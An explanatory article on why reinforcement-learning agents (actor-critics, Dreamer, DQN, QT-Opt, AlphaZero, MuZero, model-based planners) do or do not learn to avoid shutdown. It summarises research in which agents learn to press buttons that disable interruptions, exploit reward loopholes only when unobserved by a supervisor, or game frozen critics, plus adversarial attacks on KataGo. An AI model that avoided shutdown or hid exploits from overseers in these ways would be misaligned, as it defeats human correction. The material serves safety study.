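A second family of algorithms handles continuous actions, such as the torque on a motor. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the actor outputs a single action, π(s), and the training code adjusts the actor's weights to increase Q(s, π(s)) while keeping the critic's weights fixed. *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026) gives a recent version of this objective. The update multiplies how fast Q changes with the action by how fast the action changes with the actor's weights.

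Suppose the worker can choose any effort a between 0 and 1 and earns a. Then Q = a + 9, which has a slope of 1, and the slope is still 1 if continuing is worth 900. The cancellation holds at every update, not just on average, because the actor learns from the critic's slope rather than from a sampled outcome. Chance endings still add noise to the critic's training.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds the entropy bonus. Its actor learns to increase Q(s,a) − β log π(a|s), which moves it towards the exponential policy above. A term that depends only on the state again has zero gradient with respect to the action. In standard use, both DDPG and SAC deploy only the actor.

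These actors learn the critic's errors along with its accurate estimates. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a language model trained through the gradient of a frozen critic. Between iterations 250 and 1,500, the critic's score for the training batch rose from about 3 to over 80, while the true success rate on the same batch fell from 78% to 0%. Better critics did not prevent this, but refitting the critic after every actor step kept its scores realistic. A critic could also misjudge endings. If an error made continuing look more valuable after one action than after another, the actor would learn to favour the first action, even though the real risk was the same for both.

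### Dreamer: endings in imagination, none at deployment

Dreamer comes closer to having what the worker needs when the notice comes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested its third version on more than 150 tasks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. This version learns a world model, a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, the reward and a continue flag c, which is 1 if the run goes on and 0 if it ends.

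The actor learns entirely from imagined runs. Starting from states in stored experience, the actor and the world model generate a sequence with a horizon of 16 steps, and the code computes a return for each step:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here v is the critic's value, and λ sets the balance between that value and the rest of the imagined run. At the horizon, the critic's value is used in place of all later rewards. When the world model predicts that the run will end, c is 0 and later rewards are not counted. The actor's training signal is R minus the critic's value, scaled down if returns vary widely.

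This gives Dreamer an explicit prediction of endings, but the cancellation still applies. Hafner and colleagues note that subtracting an offset from the returns leaves the actor's gradient unchanged. If the world model has learned that a run continues with probability 0.9 whether the agent works or idles, the actor learns no more about endings from imagined experience than it would from real experience.

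At deployment, Dreamer samples its actions from the actor without looking ahead. Part of the world model keeps running, because it computes the compact summary of past observations that the actor takes as input. The agent doesn't use the predicted rewards, the continue flags or the critic to choose actions. Even if the world model could correctly predict that working at the notice ends the run and pulling the lever does not, the deployed agent has no step that compares the two. Further training in imagination, starting from states with the notice, could teach the actor to pull the lever, but it can't learn this while its weights are fixed.

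### Policies that receive an advantage label

Some recent robot policies take the critic's evaluation as an input. π∗0.6, a robot policy from Physical Intelligence (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), learned in this way to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successes per hour.

The value function predicts the number of steps remaining until success, as a negative number. During training, the code uses it to estimate the advantage of each recorded action. Actions whose advantage is above a task-specific threshold receive the text label "Advantage: positive" and the rest receive "Advantage: negative", except that corrections by a human operator always count as positive. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels. At deployment, the input always contains the positive label,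 and the policy generates the kind of action that went with that label in training, without using the value function.

The policy retains even less of the critic than an ordinary actor does. The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the critic's estimate for the state, so it omits how good the state itself is. The threshold then reduces the advantage to one bit. At deployment the label is always "positive". It would be the same whether the robot was facing an unfamiliar stop switch or was halfway through folding a shirt, so it gives the policy no assessment of the robot's situation.

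The critic in π∗0.6 gives continuing a negative value, because each step has a reward of −1 until the task succeeds. An agent that compared this value with zero for stopping would press the switch at once. π∗0.6 doesn't make that comparison, so the critic's negative values don't lead it to stop. To prevent the equivalent problem in training, its designers gave failed runs a large negative final reward, so that failing early would not score better than continuing.

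### When actions do affect the ending

All of this holds only if no action during training changes the chance of ending. If an action does change it, the difference in h multiplies the value of continuing, and the product updates the policy like any other advantage.

Suppose notices do appear in the worker's training, but so rarely that an ordinary state is still worth about 10, and the code records the endings as terminations. At first the policy pulls the lever half the time and works the other half, so V at the notice is 5. Working then gives a signal of 1 − 5 = −4. Pulling gives +5 when the run continues and −5 when it doesn't, or +4 on average. The gap of 8 is eight times the gap between working and idling, so the policy will soon learn to pull. It will still pull at the notice after deployment, when the critic is gone. An actor can therefore act to keep its run going, as the simulated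 hopping robots did by staying upright, but it learned to do so for particular options. Whether it would do the same with a new kind of switch depends on how the policy generalises.

In many ordinary tasks, the agent's actions affect when the run ends. π∗0.6 ends its run by finishing the job. A language model ends its answer by producing an end marker, and in the equations of Rafailov and colleagues, the action value of that marker includes no value from later steps. An action can also affect the ending indirectly, by leading to a state where the run is more likely to end.

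Both the true risks and the critic's estimates of them have to be equal across actions. Training data can make equal risks look unequal, as in Pardo and colleagues' example of the agent that lingered in its starting state. A critic trained on such data can rate one next state above another for no good reason, and the actor will learn from that difference as readily as from a real one.

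## Agents that choose by comparing Q-values

A greedy Q agent has no separate actor. It uses its learned critic to estimate the value of every available action and takes the one with the highest value, so the critic determines the policy for as long as the agent is in use. Yet a greedy version of the worker keeps working when the notice appears, and its run ends.

### One number for each action

The standard example is the deep Q-network (DQN). In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it to play seven video games from screen images. The network takes the last four frames as input and has one output for each valid joystick action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game. A single pass through the network gives every action's value, whereas some earlier designs took the action as a second input and needed a separate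 pass for each one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent takes the action with the largest output, except when it explores by acting at random.

Training moves Q(s,a) towards the target

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

or towards r alone if s′ is terminal. The maximum means that the target assumes the agent will take its best-rated action next, whatever it really does next. This detail later determines what the agent learns from being interrupted.

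### Why the largest Q-value is not a verdict on continuing

In an ordinary state, none of these Q-values is the value of ending the run. The worker's network returns 10 for working and 9 for idling. Both values include 9 for later steps, which cancels here too when the agent compares them.

One network design makes this visible. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the last layers of a Q-network into two streams. One stream outputs a single number V for the state, and the other outputs an advantage A for each action. The network then combines them:

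Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (average of A(s,·) over all actions)

The last term makes V the plain average of the Q-values. Without it, the split would be arbitrary, because adding 5 to V and subtracting 5 from every A would give the same Q-values. For the worker, V is 9.5 and the centred advantages are +0.5 for working and −0.5 for idling. A higher value for continuing would raise V without changing the advantages.

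Wang and colleagues point out that the agent needs only the advantage stream to act. Deleting the value stream after training would not change the agent's behavior. In Enduro, a racing game, they checked which parts of the screen each stream was sensitive to. The value stream responded to the score and to the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage stream responded to little on the screen until a car was directly ahead. Much of what the network had learned about its longer-term prospects was therefore in the value stream, which does not affect the agent's choice of action.

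Now the notice appears. The network has never seen it, and pulling the lever resembles idling.

| Action | Network's output | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 1 |
| Pull the lever | 9 | 9 |

The agent works, receives 1, and the run ends. Its estimate for the lever happens to be correct, but its estimate for working is wrong because it still includes 9 for steps that will never happen.

The agent would still work if the network responded to the notice by lowering its value for every action equally. Suppose V fell from 9.5 to 0.5 and the advantages stayed the same. The outputs for working and idling would then be 1 and 0, which are both correct, but the output for the lever would also be 0, so working would still have the highest value. For the agent to choose the lever, the network has to lower its value for working without lowering its value for pulling the lever. Training never rewarded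 this distinction, because every action carried the same risk of ending the run.

A greedy agent could still pull the lever by accident. In a single-stream network, each action's output includes its own estimate of the ordinary future, with its own error. On the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that the best action's value exceeded the second best's by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15, so an error of 0.3% in one output could reverse their order. A high value for continuing allows larger errors, but they are as likely to favour a useless action as one that keeps the run going. The dueling design reduces the problem by estimating the ordinary future once for all actions, and it outscored a single-stream network of similar size on 43 of 57 games.

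### New places, changed actions and new commands

A greedy agent relies on its network's Q-values even when an option is new. The cleaning robot's value for driving onto the switch will mostly reflect the value it learned for driving forward elsewhere, and its value for the dock will stay the same even though reaching the dock now ends the run.

If a "shut down" command is added to the agent's actions, the network has no output for it, so the agent has no Q-value to compare. Adding that output to the example network in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* would require 512 new weights, one for each unit in the last hidden layer, and a bias. Until someone trains these, the value they produce is unrelated to what the command does.

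There is a way round this that gives the value of continuing a direct influence on the choice. Ending the run is worth zero by definition, so an engineer could add the command with its value fixed at 0. The three workers from earlier, which behave identically in training, would then part ways:

| Reward for working | Q(work) | Q(idle) | Fixed value of shutting down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
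| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 | Work |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Tie between working and shutting down |
| −1 | −10 | −11 | 0 | Shut down |

The value of continuing no longer cancels, because the fixed zero does not include it. The agent now compares continuing with stopping, without any further training, and its decision depends on the sign of a number that previously had no effect on its choice. An untrained output close to zero would have much the same effect by accident.

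This works only for an option that ends the run at once. An option that prevents an ending has no value fixed by definition. The lever's value depends on where it leads and how likely the run is to continue.

### A sampler proposes and a critic picks

A critic for a robot arm cannot have one output for each possible movement. One solution is to make the action an input to the critic, propose a limited number of actions, and choose among them by their Q-values.

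*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used this method to teach robot arms to pick objects out of a bin. The system has no actor, so at each step it samples 64 candidate actions and scores each with the Q-network. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the best 6, draws 64 more actions from that distribution, and scores those too. It runs this search both to compute training targets and to control the real robot. After training on about 580,000 recorded grasp attempts and 28,000 more made with the latest policy, it succeeded on 96% of attempts with objects it had not seen, compared with 78% for an earlier method.

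Unusually, each QT-Opt action includes a command that can end the run. A run earns a reward of 1 if the robot is holding an object high enough at the end, and each step before that carries a penalty of 0.05. The Q-network therefore learns to value stopping and continuing on the same scale. Suppose the present grip would hold half the time, so that stopping now has a value of 0.5. If four more steps would allow a better grip that holds 90% of the time, continuing has a value of 0.9 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.7, ignoring discounting, and the robot should try again. If the present grip would already hold 95% of the time, more steps would mostly add penalties, and the robot should stop.

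Here the critic does compare continuing with ending at the moment of action. But the robot could end its own runs throughout training and was rewarded according to how each ending turned out, experience that the worker lacked. QT-Opt shows that comparing Q-values can produce a preference between continuing and ending if the training data contain both. It doesn't show how the critic would value pressing an unfamiliar stop button within the gripper's reach.

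Searching for the highest score also tends to find actions that the critic overrates. When Kalashnikov and colleagues trained only on previously recorded data, success on new objects was 87%. The 28,000 extra grasps raised it to 96%. They suggest this was probably because the robot tried actions that its critic had wrongly scored highly, and the results corrected the scores. Training can't correct the critic's score in this way for an option that appears only afterwards.

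Other systems differ mainly in where the candidates come from. In Wolpertinger, a 2015 design for very large sets of actions, the actor outputs a point in a continuous space, and the critic chooses among the real actions nearest to that point. BCQ and IDQL learn from recorded data and draw their candidates from a generative model of the actions in that data. V-GPS (2024) samples actions from a general-purpose robot policy and chooses among them with a separately trained value function, without retraining the policy. DexWAC, the robot controller mentioned earlier, is a recent system of the same type.

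In all of these, an option has to be proposed before the critic can score it. If the proposer gives pulling the lever a probability of 1%, a batch of 32 independent samples includes it a little over a quarter of the time, and at 0.1%, about 3% of the time. BCQ deliberately restricts its candidates to actions like those in the data, because a critic's scores are least reliable for other actions. The same restriction would tend to exclude a new way of keeping the run going, however highly the critic might score it. When pulling the lever is among the candidates, the agent compares its score with those of the other candidates, which all include the ordinary future, as in DQN.

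A recommender system can face the same choice with somebody else's session in place of its own run. SlateQ (2019), which Google researchers tested live on YouTube, chooses a set of videos to show a user. For each video i it learns a value Q(s,i), which covers the user's engagement with that video and with whatever the user goes on to watch. The value of showing a set is the sum of these, weighted by the chance that the user picks each one:

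Q(s, set) = Σᵢ P(user picks i | s, set) × Q(s,i)

Engagement ends when the user leaves. In the training data, some videos make users more likely to stay than others, so the value of further engagement does not cancel out when the system compares Q-values. The deployed system can therefore favour a video because of what the user is likely to watch afterwards. As with QT-Opt, the learned value of continuing affects the choice because actions affected when episodes ended during training. But this value concerns the user's departure and does not give the recommender an estimate of how much reward it would lose by being switched off.

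### What Q-learning learns from being overruled

In the cases so far, the agent has met the new option only after training. If people interrupt it during training, it might learn to avoid or prevent interruptions. Whether it does depends on the learning rule and on how the training data record the interruptions.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy during which a supervisor chooses the agent's actions. They call an agent safely interruptible if it ends up with a policy that would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again.

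In one example, an agent moves between two rooms, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. Staying in room 1 gives a reward of 0.9 per step. Moving to room 2 gives a reward of 1, as does each step spent there, but a supervisor sometimes forces the agent back to room 1, which gives 0. Without interruptions, the value of staying in room 1 is 1.8, and the value of moving to room 2 and staying there is 2. If the supervisor intervenes half the time, the value of moving to room 2 falls to 1.6.

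Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning whose target is r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action taken next. When the supervisor forces the agent back, the forced action enters the target. Sarsa therefore learns the lower value for room 2 and stays in room 1, where the supervisor can't intervene. Q-learning's target uses the highest-valued action in room 2 even when the supervisor prevents it. Its estimate stays at 2, so it keeps going to room 2 however often the supervisor sends it back.

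Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also showed that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs assume the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so the supervisor can't interrupt every time from the start, though the probability of interruption may rise slowly towards 1.

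### The off-switch gridworld

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested this with neural networks in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their agent walks through a small warehouse to a goal that gives a reward of 50, and it loses 1 for each step. It has to pass through a corridor that contains an interruption cell. Half the time, entering that cell freezes the agent there until the run ends, and it keeps losing 1 per step. A button off the direct route switches the interruptions off, so the agent earns the most reward by making a detour to press it.

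A2C and Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, each trained for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds. The results average the best 15 runs for each agent. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow walked straight into the corridor without pressing it.

Rainbow's result depended on a small change to the code. When the agent is interrupted, it tries to go left, towards the goal, but the environment makes it go up, into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to record this action as "up". The data then show that going up wastes a step and going left leads on to the goal, so the estimate for "left" stays high and the agent doesn't learn to avoid the cell. If the code records "left" instead, the data show that going left often leaves the agent stuck, and pressing the button becomes worth the detour.

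Rainbow consults its critic at every step, but it ignores the button that disables interruptions because its training rule kept the reward lost to interruptions out of the critic's estimates. A2C disables the interruptions even though it discards its critic after training, because the critic's estimates had already trained the actor to do so.

### Which next action enters the target

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the distinction between off-policy and on-policy learning does not explain the difference, although Leike and colleagues had attributed it to that distinction. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another, whereas on-policy methods such as Sarsa and A2C learn about the policy they follow.

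They define a modified-action Markov decision process, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning environment with one addition: a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment carries out action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. A supervisor's override fits this description, and so does a damaged motor. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

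Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

The equation does not contain P_A, so its solution is the same as in an environment where nobody modifies the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with a table of values converges to this solution if the agent experiences every action in every state infinitely often.

Sarsa can be split into two on-policy versions. Empirical Sarsa computes its target using the action that the environment carried out, while virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. In a version of the off-switch environment, empirical Sarsa learned to disable the switch, but virtual Sarsa and Q-learning did not. An evolution strategy, which adjusts whole policies according to the total reward they earn, also learned to disable it.

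Ignoring overrides can leave the agent worse off. In another environment, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drink it because they estimate values as if they could still walk straight to the goal. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoid it.

A third environment offers the agent a task in reality or in simulation, and both versions have a loophole in the reward. A supervisor checks how the agent's policy behaves in simulation. If the policy exploits the loophole there, the supervisor aborts the agent's attempt at the real task, and the agent receives a penalty of 3. Q-learning chose the real task and tried to exploit the loophole in both versions. The supervisor caught it every time, and its reward fell from about 2 early in training to about −3. The evolution strategy learned to avoid the loophole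 in simulation and exploit it in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable despite its low reward, because its behaviour makes the loophole obvious to the supervisor.

### Interruptions that look like part of the world

These results hold only if, when the agent is interrupted, the designer records the action that was carried out. Langlois and Everitt note that if the designer records the action the agent proposed, Q-learning treats the override as part of the environment's response to that action and learns to avoid being overridden.

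This probably explains a result that seems to contradict the theorem. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) used Q-learning in a small grid where the agent earned 10 for each step in a work cell and −1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human occasionally pressed a button, and remote control then moved the agent away from its work. The agent could disable the button. When it was interrupted during training, it learned to take a detour to disable the button before going to work, earning a total of 9,945 per run. The remote control most likely entered the data as a change of position, with nothing to mark it as someone else's action.

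In the same study, Riedl and Harrison trained an agent without interruptions, then pressed the button 50 times in a run of 1,000 steps. The agent's total reward fell from 9,967 to 5,655, but it never disabled the button, even though it chose every action by comparing learned values and had a large reward to gain from continuing its work. In training, disabling the button had only ever used up time, and the agent's values reflected that. This result is what the cancellation predicts, but the test is a mild one, because a table of values cannot generalise and the agent had already been able to try the disabling action.

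Their remedy is to switch the interrupted agent's inputs and outputs to a simulation in which it appears to keep working, so the training data contain no loss from the interruption. With this remedy, the agent did not learn to disable the button.

With several learners, one agent's interruptions can become part of another agent's environment. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Braking slows both cars down, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Q-learning can ignore the braking in Adam's car, where it is an override, but to Bob's car it is part of how the car in front behaves. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that Q-learning loses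 this protection when each agent sees only its own actions, and that a signal marking interrupted steps restores it by letting the agents leave those steps out of their training data.

### A shutdown recorded as a termination

Q-learning's indifference to overrides depends on the run continuing afterward. A forced action still leads to a next state, and Q-learning uses the maximum value over the actions available there, so its estimate reflects what the agent could have done. If the run is terminated, there is no next state, and the loss of all later reward lowers the value of the action that came before.

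Suppose the notice occasionally appears during the worker's training. If a supervisor sometimes responds by making the agent idle, and the code records those steps as idling, the value of working stays at 10 and the agent has no reason to touch the lever. If the run ends instead and the code records a termination, the agent learns to pull the lever, as the actor-critic worker did. After training, it still chooses to pull the lever by comparing Q-values, which are now accurate.

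Leike and colleagues point out that if a shutdown brings a return of 0, an agent can do better by preventing or causing it, unless its expected future reward is exactly zero. The worker that receives −1 for each step of work would learn to let the run end. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of an agent that receives advance notice of an interruption, and suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

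## Search that scores future states with a critic: AlphaZero, MuZero and related planners

When the notice came, the greedy Q agent kept working because its value for working still included 9 for steps that would never happen. A planner can avoid this mistake because it needs its critic only for the states where its lookahead stops. If its model predicts that working ends the run, there is no later state for the critic to score on that branch, so the planner's value for working leaves out the 9.

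The best-known planner of this kind is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its single network, which has two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each move, and the critic output gives the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero uses both outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search at every move, during training and afterwards.

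### One simulation, step by step

The search grows a tree. The present state is the root, and each branch is an action that leads to the state it would produce. Before each move, the program repeats the following steps, which together make up one simulation:

1. Select: start at the root and follow the highest-scoring branch from each state until the path leaves the tree.
2. Expand: use the model to compute the new state, and add it to the tree.
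3. Evaluate: run the network on the new state to get V and a probability for each action there.
4. Back up: return along the path and update the average value and the visit count of every branch on it.

The backed-up value combines predicted rewards with V, the critic's estimate for the new state. If the new state is three actions from a branch, that branch receives r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V. Board games give no reward until they end, and γ is 1, so AlphaZero usually backs up V alone. These backed-up values let the search rank actions using a state-value critic.

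At each state on the path, the search picks the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value backed up through action a so far, and the rest is an exploration bonus. P(a) is the policy prior, the probability that the policy network assigns to a, so the search tries actions with a high prior first. N is the total number of visits to all actions from this state, and n(a) is the number of visits to a. An action's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it and grows slowly, through √N, as the search visits other actions. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus relative to Q.

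In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. Its policy learned to reproduce the search's visit counts, and its critic learned to predict the result of the game. In matches, it played the move with the most visits, even if another move had a higher Q-value. Visit counts and Q-values usually rank moves the same way because the search keeps returning to moves with high values, but a good move discovered late may not get the most visits before the search ends.

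Q is an average over many evaluated positions, so Silver and colleagues expect the critic's errors to largely cancel within a branch. Traditional chess programs instead back up the single best line, which carries the largest error to the root. But averaging can't remove an error that every position in the branch shares.

### What the search does when a game is over

AlphaZero has the rules of each game in its code. The search uses them to compute the position after each move and to check whether the game is over. When a path reaches a finished game, the search scores it by the rules and backs up that result instead of the critic's estimate.

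During training, the designers stopped chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length and scored them as draws. In the terms used earlier, this is a termination with a result of 0 rather than a truncation. The critic receives the move count as an input, so it can learn that a draw is approaching. All these endings end only the game, since no legal move can switch off the computer, and a long win receives the same reward as a short one.

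MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, has to learn its model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent with three learned functions. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state, a set of numbers internal to the network. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts the policy and the value from a hidden state. Training runs the model forward five steps at a time and adjusts it so that its predicted rewards, values and policies better match what the agent recorded.

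MuZero's search gets no signal that a game has ended, so it uses the network's value for every state, including terminal ones, and can continue past the end of the game. To make this harmless, the training code treats terminal states as absorbing, meaning that every action from one leads back to it. The result of a board game counts as a reward on the final move, so the correct value afterwards is zero, and the network has to keep predicting zero however far the search continues.

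MuZero's predictions are good enough for familiar games. It slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go, and it matched a search that used the true rules when both had ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training. But AlphaZero scores a finished game exactly even in an unfamiliar position, while MuZero's score depends on having learned from similar endings.

### The lever at first sight

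Now give the worker a tree search. Let γ be 1, and let the critic return 10 for an ordinary state, as it learned to do without ever seeing a lever. The result at the notice depends on the model:

| Model used in the search | Value of working | Value of pulling the lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator that includes the notice's rule | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Pull |
| Learned model that misses the notice | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Work |

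With the correct simulator, the agent pulls the lever the first time it sees it, without further training. The simulator supplies all the new information, so the critic only has to score the ordinary state the lever leads to.

With the same search, the earlier worker with negative rewards lets the run end, because working scores −1 and pulling scores −11. The two workers behaved identically in training, but they act differently under search because their critics differ.

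With the learned model, the agent works and loses the run. All its experience supports the prediction that 9 more will follow on average after a step of work, and nothing in that experience connects a notice with an ending. Extra simulations repeat the error because each one uses the same model. MuZero's design could make this worse by losing the text of the notice before the search begins. Its hidden state need only retain what helps to predict rewards, values and policies, and this kind of notice never affected any of them.

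A learned model doesn't have to predict the ending with certainty, though. If it predicts that the run continues with probability q after a step of work, working scores 1 + 10q, which is below 9 whenever q is below 0.8. The usual figure is 0.9, so a fairly small drop in q would be enough.

The search also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose the notice warns that the run will end after five more steps of work unless the agent pulls the lever now, and the critic still returns 10 for every state along the way. A planner with a correct simulator that looks three steps ahead gets:

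- Working: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 10
- Pulling, then working: 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 9

The agent chooses to work because its lookahead stops before the ending. With a five-step lookahead, the value of working falls to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 ≈ 4.1, while pulling is still worth 9. Tree search is partly protected from this mistake because its depth isn't fixed. It extends the branches that look best, so the critic's overestimate for working would lead it to search further along that branch, towards the ending.

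### How the policy prior can hide the lever

Until the selection rule first picks the lever, the lever's score contains no information about where it leads, so even a perfect model and critic cannot help.

To put a number on this, take the original one-step notice and divide all values by 10, so that working is worth 0.1 and pulling is worth 0.9. Suppose there are only these two actions, an untried action starts with Q = 0, and c = 1.25. After N visits to working and none to the lever, the scores are

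- Working: 0.1 + 1.25 × P(work) × √N / (1 + N)
- Lever: 0 + 1.25 × P(lever) × √N

If the lever's prior is 0.1, it takes 11 visits for its score to exceed that of working (0.415 against 0.411). Once the search has tried the lever and recorded a value of 0.9, it keeps returning to that action. But to become the most visited action, the lever must still make up for the visits working has already received.

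| Prior of the lever | Visits to working before the first try | Simulations until the lever has the most visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 23 |
| 0.001 | about 8,300 | about 16,600 |

With a budget of 800 simulations, the lever needs a prior of about 0.65% to end up as the agent's choice. With 50 simulations, which MuZero used for Atari video games, it needs about 5.4%. The required prior is much lower when the agent has more time to search. In its chess matches, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second for up to a minute. At that speed, a search would first try an action with a prior of 0.1% after about a tenth of a second, and one with a prior of 0.01% after about 660,000 visits, or eight seconds.

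These figures depend on details of the rule. In MuZero, c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits, which reduces 8,300 to about 6,150. The value the search assumes for an untried action matters more. If it assumed 0.1 for the lever, the same value as for working, it would try the lever after 9 visits with the larger prior and after about 1,000 with the smaller one.

The lever is likely to have a low prior if training contained no useful levers. Schrittwieser and colleagues exclude illegal actions only at the root of MuZero's search tree. Deeper in the tree, the search relies on the network, which quickly learns to give almost no probability to actions that never occur in its training data. The same learning would suppress a legal action that had never been available. During self-play, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root, which helps the search find neglected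 moves, and the policy is then trained on them. A deployed agent with fixed weights lacks this training step, so it would have to rediscover the lever at every notice.

A newly added command has no prior until an engineer assigns one by hand. In the worker's case, a prior of 6% would let even a 50-simulation search choose the lever, provided the simulator included the command. The engineer would not have to train a Q-value for the command, as DQN would require, because the critic scores the state that follows it.

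### Short lookahead in continuous control

A robot's motor commands vary continuously, so a planner cannot give each one a branch. It can instead sample whole sequences of actions, simulate each for a few steps and add the critic's estimate at the end. One such method is LOOP, short for "learning off-policy with online planning". Sikchi (2022), in *Improving RL with lookahead*, writes the quantity to maximise over the next H actions as

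r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴV(s_H)

Lookahead is meant to make the agent rely less on the critic, whose errors can be large, and more on a learned model of what happens next. The size of this shift depends on the number of lookahead steps, H. For an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step, with γ = 0.9 and V = 10, the critic contributes 7.29 of the total value of 10 after a three-step lookahead, and about 1.2 after twenty steps.

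This formula has no term for the end of a run. If working at the notice ends the run, the sum still adds V for whatever state the model predicts next. TD-MPC2, a planner that Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested on 104 simulated control tasks, also lacks such a term. Its model predicts the next hidden state, the reward and an action value, but not whether the run continues. Its critic's training target is r + γQ at every step, without the flag that would remove γQ when the run ends.

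Hansen and colleagues could leave terminations out because no event in their tasks could end a run early. Every run lasted a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 1,000 depending on the task, so in effect all the data ended in truncations. A worker trained this way would work through the notice, like the earlier worker that learned from truncations.

In such a planner, better predictions of the physical world might not be enough to account for being switched off. The model could represent a switched-off robot as a state in which nothing earns reward, but the critic, which never trained on such states, would also need to give them a value near zero. Dreamer's world model has the output this planner lacks, a continue flag that predicts whether the episode will go on, but Dreamer doesn't use it to choose actions once deployed. An engineer could also write the ending into the lookahead by hand.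 Sikchi lists the ability to add constraints during deployment, including ones that change over time, as an advantage of planning over a plain actor.

The learned policy limits these planners too. TD-MPC2 takes some of its candidate sequences from its policy and starts each search from the previous step's solution. LOOP goes further and penalises plans that stray from its actor. The reason is that its critic learns the value of following the actor, which is much cheaper to evaluate than the planner, and training becomes unstable if the two behave very differently. The resulting plan distribution is

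p(plan) ∝ p_actor(plan) × exp(return / η)

where a smaller η gives the predicted return more influence. Suppose that there are just two plans, that the model does predict the ending, and that the actor gives the lever a probability of 0.001. The returns are 9 and 1. With η = 1, the planner would give the lever a probability of 75%, and with η = 2, only 5%. Here a higher value of continuing can make up for a low prior, which it can't do in the tree search before the first visit. In practice LOOP estimates this distribution from samples, so at least one sampled plan would have to include the lever.

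### Resigning and passing

Board-game programs have already used learned evaluations to decide when to end a game. In its matches, AlphaZero resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%.

The program resigns when a rule outside the search compares the evaluation with a fixed threshold and finds it too low. Resigning offers no advantage within the search itself, since it is a certain loss and playing on might not be. As with the shutdown command that an engineer fixed at 0, the decision depends on the level of the estimate rather than on a difference between actions. If the evaluation is too low, the program resigns games that it could have saved.

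In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. KataGo, a strong open-source program of the AlphaZero type, had this option throughout its training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that tricks KataGo into passing too early. The opponent secures one corner and leaves a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. Human players would agree to remove those stones as lost, but under the computer rules KataGo trained on, they stay. The area around them then doesn't count for KataGo, so it loses when both players pass.

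Without search, KataGo passed in 247 of 250 games and lost all of them. After its last move in every game, its critic put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, the critic predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86. The critic didn't cause these losses, because without search KataGo plays directly from its policy and the critic's output has no effect on the move. The policy and critic share most of a network and were trained on the same games, and both were wrong about the same positions.

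The critic takes part when search is on. Wang and colleagues measured how much search KataGo needed against the passing attack and against a later one, which lures it into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The table gives the share of games each attack won against KataGo without added defences. The passing attack's results at 8 and 16 visits come from a stronger version that simulates KataGo's search.

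| KataGo's search per move | Passing attack | Ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 visits | 88% | |
| 16 visits | 8% | |
| 32 visits or more | Attack fails | |
| 4,096 visits | | 97% |
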